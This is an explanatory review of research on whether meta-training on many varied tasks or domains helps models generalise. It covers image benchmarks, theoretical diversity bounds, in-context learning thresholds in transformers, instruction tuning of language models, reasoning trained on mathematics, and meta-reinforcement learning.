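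Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, calculated the diversity coefficient for many benchmarks. It was 0.119 for miniImageNet and 0.110 for aircraft, compared with 0.173 for Meta-Dataset. But it was 0.167 for Omniglot, so by this measure one collection of characters is nearly as diverse as Meta-Dataset's ten collections combined. The coefficient also depends on the probe, and Meta-Dataset's value drops to 0.149 with a larger one.

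They compared MAML with ordinary pretraining, using the same network and optimiser and training every model until it stopped improving. They reported the difference as an effect size, which is the gap between the two average accuracies divided by the typical variation between tasks. Pretraining was ahead by 0.09 on benchmarks with a coefficient below 0.146, and MAML was ahead by 0.105 on those above it. Both effects are small, since by convention even 0.2 counts as small. In most of the experiments, an effect size of 0.06 corresponded to about one percentage point of accuracy, so both gaps are under two points.

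The differences between individual collections are much larger than the averages show. Textures and aircraft both have low diversity, but pretraining did better on textures by up to 1.33, and MAML did better on aircraft by up to 1.01. In the low-diversity group, pretraining won 20 comparisons and MAML won 19. Something other than the coefficient must explain most of these results.

MAML's advantage looks clearer in the high-diversity group, where it won 18 comparisons and lost 6, but another 18 showed no real difference. Half of MAML's wins also came from a single combined dataset, which Miranda and colleagues tested with networks of eight sizes.

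The earlier paper reported the opposite trend on artificial data, where the advantage of pretraining grew with diversity. Each task was to tell which of several bell-shaped distributions a point came from. In the same paper, MAML and pretraining performed about equally on miniImageNet, at 62.4% and 60.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Neither paper shows whether a diverse training set makes a model better, because both compare two training methods on the same benchmark. One method can improve relative to the other even when both perform worse. Miranda and colleagues also don't study transfer to new domains.

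### Variety or similarity to the test

A varied training set is more likely to contain something similar to the test tasks, so a gain that comes from similarity can look like a gain from variety. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) tried to separate the two effects using earthquake recordings.

Each task was to decide whether a five-second recording contained a faint seismic signal. The researchers simulated the signals using five settings, such as the frequency and the type of source, and gave each setting three values. This produced 3⁵ = 243 tasks, all with signals mixed into real background noise. They trained a separate network on each task and rated two tasks as similar if their networks represented the recordings in similar ways. Networks transferred better between tasks rated as more similar.

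They grouped the tasks by similarity, set aside a branch of 102 for testing, and meta-trained small networks on the remaining tasks with Reptile and a simplified MAML. One version sampled every training task with equal probability. The other gave each branch of the similarity tree equal weight, so that a large cluster of near-identical tasks would not dominate. The second version therefore trained on a more varied mix from the same pool of tasks.

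The extra spread lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks but raised it on a second test set of real earthquakes. The new sampling gave more weight to training tasks unlike the simulated tests and to tasks more like the real earthquakes. In both cases, accuracy rose or fell with the training tasks' similarity to the test tasks, not with their spread.

This result is neat because the same change in sampling had opposite effects, but it comes from only two test sets. Myren and colleagues also found that their similarity measure was incomplete, because the models adapted slowly to the real earthquakes even though these scored as moderately similar to the simulations. They didn't vary the number of training tasks, and it's unclear whether the same pattern would hold for images or larger networks.

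### Coverage, shared features and competition

Adding domains to meta-training can affect a model in at least three ways. The added domains may include the test domain or a similar one. The model may learn features that several domains share and that also work in a new one. Performance may also drop, because the model has to fit more domains with the same weights and training time.

The clearest evidence that coverage matters comes from an experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues. They removed all the classes related to aircraft, birds or fungi from JFT, about 3% of the images, and trained the same kind of network again. Accuracy on aircraft and birds fell substantially, although some 290 million other images remained. Removing only the exact copies of test images made almost no difference, so those copies do not explain the drop. The amount of data and the range of other subjects hardly changed,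 so the loss must come mainly from the missing classes.

None of these image experiments isolates the effect of shared features, because none varies only the number of domains. The traffic-sign test in Meta-Dataset comes close, but the broad training also had more classes and fewer ImageNet episodes. The repeated-batch experiment by Kumar and colleagues kept signs out of training in every condition, and the 13-point drop for CNAPs suggests that the model had learned something more widely useful from the missing tasks. But a repeated batch reduces the number of classes and may still include several domains, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from more classes or more domains.

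Kumar and colleagues suggest that very different tasks can compete when a limited meta-learner has to fit them all at once, a problem similar to Simpson's paradox. Suppose one group of points is (1, 6) and (2, 7), and another is (6, 1) and (7, 2). Within each group, y rises by 1 when x rises by 1. But the best single straight line fitted to all four points falls by 0.92 per step, which is wrong for both groups. Kumar and colleagues did not check whether a similar effect occurs inside their networks.

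In a more practical example from Bohdal and colleagues, a network that recognises objects may benefit from features that stay the same when the picture rotates, whereas one that outlines objects may need features that rotate with it. Training on both tasks pushes the network towards conflicting features.

ImageNet accuracy may fall after broad training because the domains compete for the network's capacity, or because the network trains on fewer ImageNet episodes. SUR avoids competition over weights by training each feature extractor separately, but a comparison with a shared network would also need to match their total size. A direct test would keep the number of ImageNet episodes fixed while adding the other seven collections, and repeat this with networks of several sizes. If ImageNet accuracy still fell, and fell less in larger networks, competition for capacity would be the likely cause.

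## How much of the task space training must cover

Image collections differ in many ways at once, so an experimenter can rarely change only the number of training tasks or only their spread. In theoretical work and experiments with artificial tasks, the researcher can change each separately, because they define every possible task in advance.

### A bound based on spread

In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) studied a model that learns in two stages. It first uses t training tasks to learn one shared representation, which turns each input into r features. It then freezes the representation and fits an output layer to m examples of a new task. In the simplest version, each task j has a coefficient vector α_j, which gives the weight of each of the r features in the answer.

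The diversity of the training tasks, ν, is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix

(1/t) Σ_j α_j α_jᵀ

This eigenvalue, ν, is the average squared size of the coefficient vectors along the direction where that average is smallest. If no task uses some direction, ν is zero, and the training data can't distinguish a representation that is right in that direction from one that is wrong.

With n examples of each training task, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the error on the new task is at most about

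(1/ν) √((C_h + t C_f)/(nt)) + √(C_f/m)

where C_h is the complexity of the representation and C_f that of the output layer. The first term is the error that the new task inherits from an imperfect representation. The second comes from fitting the output layer to only m examples. Low diversity increases only the first.

Suppose r = 2 and every coefficient vector has length 1, so the two eigenvalues add up to 1. If half the tasks have the vector (0.995, 0.1) and half have (0.995, −0.1), the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01, and the inherited error is multiplied by 100. If the tasks are instead split evenly between (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the error is multiplied by 2. Neither factor depends on the number of tasks.

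More data can make up for low diversity, but slowly. The upper bound on the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so cancelling a 50-fold difference takes 2,500 times as many examples of every task. Adding tasks without adding examples per task lowers the bound less, because each new task needs its own output layer. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

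Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, derived a similar bound for squared error. For linear representations, they also allow the inputs to differ between tasks. The training inputs must have at least c times the variance of the new task's inputs in every direction where the new inputs vary, and the bound on the inherited error is proportional to 1/c. If the new inputs have a variance of 1 in some direction and the training inputs only 0.01, this part of the bound is 100 times larger than with equal variances. If the training inputs don't vary in that direction, there is no guarantee.

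For neural networks, both papers assume that the inputs in every task come from the same distribution. In an example from Du and colleagues, each task is to decide whether an ImageNet picture belongs to a particular class. Both papers also assume that one representation suits the training tasks and the new task. Moving from photographs to X-rays breaks the first assumption and may break the second, so a high ν on photographs provides no guarantee for X-rays.

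Measuring ν for a real network is also hard, because nobody knows the true coefficient vectors. Bouniot and colleagues relied on the networks' learned classifiers to measure how evenly tasks use the feature space. They also proved that a prototypical network whose prototypes all have length 1 will spread them fairly evenly if it minimises its loss. An even spread of learned classifiers may therefore reflect the training method as well as the variety of the tasks.

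*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) extends this definition of diversity to in-context learning. With few training tasks, unlimited examples of each can minimize training error but still do little to improve performance on new tasks. In the paper's experiments, transformers could learn new tasks after training on fairly few tasks, and they did better when the new task was close to the training tasks.

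### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers from random weights on linear functions to find out how many training tasks they need. Each task was a vector w of eight coefficients, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model saw up to 16 inputs x and predicted the answer to each, wᵀx plus random noise, from the earlier inputs and their answers.

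The researchers drew a fixed set of M tasks and trained the model on them, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They varied M but kept the task distribution and the total amount of training data the same. They then tested the model on new vectors from that distribution and compared it with two ideal predictors.

One predictor is the best possible if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training vectors:

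ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−E_i/2σ²)

where E_i is the total squared error of training vector w_i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor, ridge regression, is the best possible when w can be any vector from the bell-shaped distribution:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y contains the answers and I is the identity matrix.

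Suppose tasks have one coefficient, w, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and the new task is w = 5. The noise variance is 0.25, the value Raventós and colleagues used. Given the example x = 1, y = 5, the first predictor estimates w as almost exactly 3. More examples can't raise the estimate above 3, because it is always a weighted average of 1 and 3. Ridge regression estimates 4 after one such example and 4.88 after ten.

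With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the first predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and at 32,768 tasks it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression did.

Raventós and colleagues place the threshold between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, because the effect of extra training data reverses there. From about 1,000 tasks up to the threshold, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression and made it more specialised, while above the threshold it moved the model closer. Extra data without extra tasks can therefore make a model worse at new tasks.

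Above the threshold, the model succeeds because it does not reach the lowest possible loss on its training tasks. The weighted average would achieve that loss, and the transformer had enough data to get closer to it. Meta-trained networks often come close to the Bayesian ideal for their training distribution, but this one learned a more general procedure.

Even 64 random vectors use all eight directions fairly evenly, so these tasks are already diverse by the measure Tripuraneni and colleagues use. A lack of spread therefore can't explain the failures below the threshold. Their two-stage model has a built-in step that always fits new coefficients to a new task. A transformer has to learn how to fit coefficients, and with few training tasks it can do well on them by choosing from a stored list instead.

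The model might also generalise only because training ended too early, and with more training it might use the stored list instead. To test this, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, and its threshold stayed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold could still change with much longer training.

The model may instead have stored the list imprecisely. An imprecise list would do better on new tasks than an exact one, because it also covers vectors close to those in training. Raventós and colleagues calculated how well such a list would do with the best possible amount of imprecision, and the transformer still did better.

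The threshold rises with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is slow compared with the exponential growth in the number of stored vectors needed to have one close to every possible task. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper also raised the threshold, perhaps because a larger model can store more tasks. Weight decay lowered the threshold, but the model's predictions became less accurate.

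### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change in image classification. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a single collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the ten labels and multiplied every image by the same random matrix, making each new pixel a random mixture of all the old ones. The transformer read a sequence of images and labels from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

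As the number of training tasks grew, the models went through three stages:

- **Memorising.** The model answered correctly on training tasks from the first image, and more examples didn't improve its accuracy.
- **Identifying the task.** The model improved as it read more examples, but only on tasks it had trained on.
- **General learning.** The model also improved with more examples on new tasks, including tasks made from pictures of clothing.

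General learning required at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough model. Within 50,000 training steps, it also required enough tasks in each batch. With smaller batches or too many tasks in total, training could stall on a long plateau where the loss hardly fell. Giving part of every batch the same label order removed the plateau, so a less varied mixture made general learning easier to reach.

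The table shows accuracy after 99 labelled examples, with training on tasks made from digits. Guessing would score about 10%. Gradient descent trains a new network on each test task. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence with a much smaller memory.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
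| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

The transformer did as well on clothing as one trained directly on clothing, so thousands of tasks made from one image collection were enough for it to learn a procedure that worked on another. But the random mixing removes the shapes that make digits look different from clothes, so the model couldn't specialise in the appearance of digits. It also couldn't use edges or textures to learn faster, which probably contributes to the low scores on colour photographs and house numbers.

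Kirsch and colleagues recovered some of that speed by passing the images through a network pretrained on ImageNet before mixing them. After meta-training on digits, the transformer reached about 45% on the colour photographs with 100 examples. It still learned its learning procedure from digits, but used features learned from a much broader set of pictures.

### A threshold in the spread of tasks

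Apart from the change of image collection, both experiments tested new tasks from much the same region as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left part of the task space out of training. Each task was a vector w of ten coefficients with length 1, a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. All training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The half-angle φ is the angle from the pole to the cap's edge, so a cap of 90° covers half the sphere and one of 180° covers all of it.

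The researchers trained one transformer for each half-angle from 15° to 180°, in steps of 15°. In both training and testing, each prompt contained up to 50 inputs drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution. They then tested each model on narrow bands of tasks at different angles from the pole, including some almost opposite it.

When the training cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did almost equally well everywhere on the sphere, including the part missing from training. Adding noise to the answers raised the threshold to about 135°.

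In ten dimensions, most of the sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the possible tasks, and a cap of 135° contains about 99%. But the fraction of tasks covered doesn't seem to determine the threshold. Goddard and colleagues again found a threshold of about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

The diversity bound can't explain this threshold. The product wwᵀ is the same for w and −w, so half the sphere gives the same average matrix as the whole sphere. Its smallest eigenvalue is 1/10, the highest possible for vectors of length 1. A two-stage model would therefore have the same guarantee after training on either, but the transformer needed more than half the sphere.

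### Why the ideal predictor fails outside the cap

Goddard and colleagues compared the transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor for each cap, which has the lowest possible average error on tasks from inside it. Its estimate is

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) P(examples | w) dw / ∫ p(w) P(examples | w) dw

where p(w) is the probability of task w in training. This is again a weighted average, and tasks outside the cap get no weight. With many examples, almost all the weight goes to the part of the cap closest to the true task.

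Suppose the cap's half-angle is 120° and the new task lies 175° from the pole. The closest task in the cap is 55° away, and using it gives an average squared error of 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85. That is only slightly better than always predicting zero, which gives an error of 1. The transformer's error was close to zero, so it can't have learned the ideal predictor for the cap. As in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues, it generalised because its predictions didn't fully reflect the assumptions that would have been best for its training tasks.

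Training on a narrow cap helps when there are few examples. Ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about where the task lies, needs ten noise-free examples to determine ten coefficients. With nine, the smallest coefficients that fit give an average squared error of 0.1. For a cap of 15°, guessing the pole gives a squared error of at most 0.07 with no examples.

Goddard and colleagues found this advantage in their narrowly trained models, which beat least squares on tasks from inside the cap when the prompt was short. They give the upper limit for this effect as about 90° in one place and about 120° in another. With long prompts, the model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares, which is the same trade-off as in the two-coefficient example.

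The narrow models also became specialised in two steps. Early in training on a 45° cap, the model used only the part of each input that pointed towards the pole. Using this part alone is a good first approximation because all the tasks point roughly the same way. The model learned to use the other directions later.

### Number and spread together

To see how the number of tasks interacts with their spread, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models. They combined the twelve half-angles with ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048, and repeated every combination four times. They counted an error below 1% of the maximum as success and found three regimes:

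| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fails | Fails |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Succeeds | Fails |
| Many, from a wide cap | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A wider cap could hurt performance when there were few tasks, because the same number of tasks had to cover a larger area. Models trained on a few widely spread tasks did badly even on new tasks from inside the cap. For success on the opposite side, neither the angle nor the number of tasks had a single threshold, because the threshold for each depended on the other.

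The two thresholds also scale differently with problem and model size. In Raventós and colleagues' study, the number of tasks needed grew with the number of coefficients and, for small models, with model size. In Goddard and colleagues' study, the angle needed stayed near 120° as the number of coefficients changed, and was the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers. The task counts in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one study defined its threshold by the effect of more data and the other by a fixed error.

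The threshold angle depended on the kind of task. It was about 135° when the model had to sort inputs into two classes. For tasks defined by a small neural network with twelve weights, it was about 60° when all twelve weights formed one point on a sphere, and about 135° when the weights of each layer formed a point on a separate sphere. So even for the same kind of function, the angle depends on how the researcher describes and samples the tasks.

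### The span of the training tasks

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a result about which unseen tasks a simple transformer can solve. Their training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces. Each subspace contains all combinations of a few directions, and the span of the subspaces contains all combinations of the directions from every subspace.

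For example, suppose every training task has the form (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0). The task (1, 1, 0) never appears in training, but it lies in the span of the training tasks because it is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which do appear. The task (0, 0, 1) lies outside the span. With enough examples in the prompt, the trained model solves (1, 1, 0) but fails completely on (0, 0, 1).

More generally, if the training tasks span q dimensions and the researchers tilt the test tasks out of that span by an angle θ, the average squared error approaches

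q sin²θ + σ²

where σ² is the noise that no predictor can remove. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 0 inside the span, 2.5 at an angle of 30° and 10 at 90°. An error of 10 is what a model would get by always answering zero.

The proof applies only to a model with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of the prompt. It also assumes that the model has reached the lowest possible training loss, that the inputs come from the same bell-shaped distribution in training and testing, and that the number of examples in each prompt goes to infinity.

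Kwon and colleagues also tested a six-layer GPT-2 transformer on prompts with up to 150 examples. Its error fell close to zero everywhere in the span of two training subspaces, but settled near the value in the formula outside that span. They found a similar pattern for curves. A model trained separately on three basic curves could learn mixtures of them, but a model trained on only one couldn't.

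Kwon and colleagues suggest that this explains why in-context learning sometimes seems to work outside its training distribution. Their explanation fits the success of the models Goddard and colleagues trained on wide caps, but not the failure of those trained on narrow ones. Even a 15° cap contains vectors that span all ten dimensions, so every task on the sphere lies within the span. The mismatch may arise because the prompts had at most 50 examples. When examples are few, assuming that the task is near the pole helps a model during training but hurts it on tasks outside the cap. A model with unlimited examples wouldn't need that assumption.

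Spreading tasks over several overlapping subspaces can also speed up training. The model learns the shared directions first, because they appear in more tasks, and then learns the others quickly. In an approximate calculation for two subspaces, the slowest part of training is at most about 17% shorter than with tasks spread evenly over the same span. Kirsch and colleagues found that adding tasks lengthened the plateau, but they added random variations rather than shared structure.

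### From artificial tasks to real domains

Some of these findings probably apply to natural data. Adding tasks helps more than collecting more examples of the same tasks, which can make a model more specialised. Even many tasks don't help much if they all leave out something a new task requires. But a model may not need training on every kind of task, because in these experiments it could learn a procedure that worked well beyond its training tasks.

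These thresholds can't be applied directly to real image or language tasks. Nobody knows the angle between classifying birds and diagnosing X-rays, or what fraction of all possible image tasks a training set covers. For language, Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity. The diversity coefficient can't be used to identify which tasks are missing, whereas Goddard and colleagues knew exactly which part of the sphere they had left out.

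A new domain usually changes the inputs as well as the task. In the main experiments on linear functions, the inputs kept the same distribution and only the coefficients changed. When Goddard and colleagues drew the training inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere, they found a less regular threshold near 105°, so the spread of the inputs matters too. They also describe earlier studies in which transformers failed on inputs from a new distribution, on a different kind of function, or on task vectors at right angles to all those in training.

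A developer could look for a threshold in real data by training models on more and more domains, keeping the amount of data constant, and testing each model on a domain left out of training. But the result might not hold for a different test domain. A model trained on photographs, drawings and satellite images could do well on paintings and still fail on X-rays, because X-rays may require features that none of the training domains needed.

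## Meta-training language models and agents on one dataset or many

Researchers have also compared narrow and broad meta-training in language models and in agents that act in simulated worlds. In a narrow example, Zhang and colleagues used a single dataset to meta-train Llama 3.2 1B, the small model that learned to absorb a passage in one gradient step.

The original model supplies the answers for this training, so correct answers aren't needed. It answers each question with the passage in its prompt. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights so that, after a gradient step on the passage, the model gives the same answer with only the question in its prompt. The results below come from training on the correct answers instead, which worked about equally well.

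One dataset was SQuAD, which consists of questions about passages. The other was WikiText, where the model takes a gradient step on the start of a text and then continues it. Both use text from Wikipedia, so they differ more in task than in subject.

Zhang and colleagues meta-trained the model on WikiText and tested it on SQuAD to find out whether the skill carries over. They first had to fine-tune it on some SQuAD questions, because it had begun to answer in long sentences like those in WikiText. In a second run, they fine-tuned and meta-trained the model at the same time. The table shows accuracy after one gradient step.

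| Training | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| No meta-training | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Meta-training on the dataset used for the test | 58.6% | 37.2% |
| Meta-training on WikiText, then fine-tuning on SQuAD | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| Meta-training on WikiText and fine-tuning on SQuAD together | 48.0% | 34.8% |

Meta-training on SQuAD raised accuracy on SQuAD by 11.3 points, while meta-training on WikiText raised it by less than one point, which could be chance. Forgetting can't explain this failure to transfer, because after the fine-tuning the model still had 5.7 of the 8.1 points it had gained on WikiText.

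The fall in accuracy on WikiText from 37.2% to 34.8% doesn't seem to be forgetting caused by the order of training, because accuracy was just as low when the two kinds of training ran together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and meta-training are different enough that one model has difficulty doing both well. The fall of 2.4 points could also be chance, because each score has a standard error of up to 2 points.

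The skill was narrow even within SQuAD. A model meta-trained to absorb one passage at a time scored 57.2% after absorbing one passage but 39.6% after sixteen, below the 42.6% scored by a model without meta-training. Meta-training on groups of sixteen passages raised the sixteen-passage score to 46.6%.

These results come from one small model and two datasets, and Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction. They expect meta-training on large, varied datasets to transfer better, but didn't have the computing power to try it. Lee, Li and Vu (2022), in *Meta Learning for Natural Language Processing*, also warn that building every task from one body of text makes a model less general across domains and languages. Researchers often do this anyway because they rarely have several suitable collections and results from a single one are easier to compare.

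### Varied and similar language tasks

In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tested broader meta-training for in-context learning. Each training sequence contained 16 solved examples of one task and a 17th whose answer the model had to predict. The model, GPT-2 Large, has 770 million weights and is far weaker than the models of 2026, so the differences between training sets matter more here than the absolute scores.

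One experiment compared two sets of 13 training tasks. The similar set contained only sentiment analysis, topic classification and hate speech detection. The varied set also included question answering, language inference and other kinds of task. The table shows average scores on 26 new tasks, with 16 solved examples in the prompt. In the reversed version of the method, the model estimates how probable the input text is given each possible label and chooses the label with the highest estimate.

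| Meta-training | Standard version | Reversed version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 42.9 |
| 13 similar tasks | 38.8 | 45.3 |
| 13 varied tasks | 45.6 | 47.2 |

In the standard version, meta-training on similar tasks was hardly better than no meta-training, while meta-training on varied tasks added more than 7 points. In the reversed version, variety added only 1.9 points.

This comparison separates variety from quantity better than most of the image experiments. Both sets had the same number of tasks, with 10,000 to 16,384 examples per task, so the total amounts of data can't have differed greatly. But the varied set may have done better because some of its tasks resembled the test tasks. There was also only one set of each kind, and the choice of tasks can matter. When Min and colleagues drew random sets of 7, 15 or 30 tasks, larger sets did better on average, but results also varied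 noticeably with which tasks were drawn.

Narrow training did more harm when the model was trained and tested without solved examples. Training on the 13 similar tasks lowered its average from 34.9 to 29.9, while training on the varied tasks left it nearly unchanged at 35.2. Because the narrowly trained model scored below the original, it may have forgotten some of what it knew as well as failed to learn a general skill.

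Min and colleagues also tested whether meta-training carries over to a different task format. Each training set contained between 33 and 43 tasks.

| Test tasks | Version | No meta-training | Trained on the same format | Trained on other formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Standard | 37.4 | 43.4 | 38.1 |
| Classification | Reversed | 46.3 | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| Question answering | Standard | 40.1 | 46.0 | 38.5 |
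| Question answering | Reversed | 40.8 | 44.9 | 41.9 |

The standard version lost almost all of its gain when the format changed. The reversed version kept all of its gain on classification and about a quarter of it on question answering. So the same training tasks can produce a general skill or a narrow one, depending on how the model uses its examples.

A change of subject hurt performance less. Some test tasks came from domains absent from meta-training, such as finance, poetry, climate and medicine. On these, meta-training on all 61 tasks raised the standard version's score from 30.6 to 35.3 and the reversed version's from 39.6 to 47.7. But GPT-2's pretraining data probably covered all these subjects, so they were absent only from meta-training.

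### Adding kinds of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) studied models that receive written instructions instead of solved examples. They made a model called FLAN by instruction-tuning a Google language model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets. They had sorted the datasets into twelve groups by kind of task.

To test the effect of breadth, they held out three groups of tasks: language inference, questions about facts, and common-sense reasoning. They then trained on one to seven of the other groups, starting with the group that had the most datasets. The average score on the three held-out groups rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. All the models trained for 30,000 steps, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. But each new group added both more tasks and a new kind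 of task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more tasks from the effect of having more varied ones.

Part of FLAN's improvement came from the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same datasets without written instructions, the model did substantially worse on new kinds of task. Instruction tuning helped less on tests that only required finishing a passage, which is close to what a language model does in pretraining. FLAN beat the original model on three of seven such tests.

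Instruction tuning substantially improved models with 68 and 137 billion weights on the three test groups, but made models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion weights worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Since these models lost abilities they already had, the result is closer to forgetting than to a failure to acquire a general skill.

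But small models don't always get worse. Min and colleagues improved a model with 770 million weights, perhaps because their prompts included solved examples. Later experiments with more tasks also got good results from fairly small models.

### More tasks or more examples

*Super-NaturalInstructions*, by Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), was the largest of these early studies. They collected 1,616 language tasks, each with a written definition and a few solved examples. For the main English test, they trained models on 757 tasks and tested them on 119 others of kinds absent from training. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how closely the wording matched a reference answer.

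They varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using a version of Google's T5 model with 3 billion weights. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by about the same amount, up to all 757. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64, so about 48,000 examples spread over 757 tasks were enough for nearly the full benefit. This fits the experiments on linear functions, where extra examples of the same tasks didn't replace extra tasks.

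Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-weight model, which has about four times as many weights, scored 48.4 after training on 128.

These results show that the number of tasks matters more than the number of examples per task, but they don't separate the number of tasks from their variety. Wang and colleagues chose the training tasks at random, so a larger sample usually included more kinds of task. They also excluded some kinds of task from training, but no subjects, so the results are weaker evidence about new domains than about new kinds of task.

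A model trained on 757 tasks could still depend heavily on the form of its prompts. Wang and colleagues trained models on prompts with a definition, a solved example or both, then tested each model on prompts with only a definition or only an example.

| Training prompts | Tested with a definition | Tested with one example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 31.1 |
| One example only | 22.1 | 43.9 |
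| Definition and one example | 42.2 | 43.8 |

A model trained only on solved examples did badly when prompted with a definition, and one trained only on definitions did badly when prompted with examples. The tasks varied widely, but the prompt format never changed, so a model could specialise in it. Training on prompts with both largely avoided the problem, even though no training prompt contained only one of them.

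### Reasoning learned from mathematics alone

By 2025, developers were training language models to reason through problems step by step. They often used mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. They hoped that training in this single domain would teach the models a general way of solving problems.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 released reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that many had improved in mathematics without improving much elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) transferred more of their gains to other areas than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the models also differed in data, size and design.

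They therefore trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to reproduce long, correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. They trained another with RL, rewarding correct final answers. The table shows the copies' scores before and after training.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
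| Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The RL model improved in every row, even though it was trained only on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores for science and planning but lowered them for programming, medicine and tasks that need little reasoning. Since both copies were trained on the same problems, the training method had a large effect on how well the gains transferred beyond mathematics.

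Much of the gain in planning may come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions and scored only 10.7. On the science, programming and medical tests together, supervised fine-tuning raised the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while RL raised it to 46.2. That RL gain is about a third of the gain in mathematics.

The planning test also dominates the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer:

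transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts ten times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. Planning accounts for about 87% of the RL-trained model's total relative gain on the four other reasoning tests.

Some of the losses may again come from the form of the answers, since supervised fine-tuning cut the score on a test of recognising made-up information from 35.7 to 2.3.

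*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also compared the two methods after training on mathematics alone. RL preserved a more even mix of skills than supervised fine-tuning, but gains outside mathematics were limited. This result is less favorable to RL than that of Huan and colleagues, though both studies found that RL did less damage than supervised fine-tuning.

The two comparisons show that training on mathematics can help in other fields. Neither included a model trained on several fields, so they don't show whether the same number of problems drawn from mathematics, science and programming would help more. Harmon and colleagues found less forgetting in a released model trained on a broad mixture than in one trained on code, but those models also differed in other ways.

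### Agents with narrow and broad experience

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks, with rewards for success, so that it can learn a new one in a few attempts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tasks usually have the same situations and possible actions, and differ only in the rewards, the starting positions or how the environment responds.

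In one example from the survey, an agent has to find a hidden goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. Only the direction of the goal changes from task to task, so the agent can learn the circle's radius and search along the edge. This is much faster than searching the whole area, but it would miss a goal twice as far away. As in the two-coefficient example, more training tasks of the same kind would not correct this.

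Beck and colleagues also give the example of a robot cook, which could practise in many kitchens and then quickly learn where things are in a new one. If all the training kitchens kept their pots in low cupboards, the robot might never learn to search high shelves.

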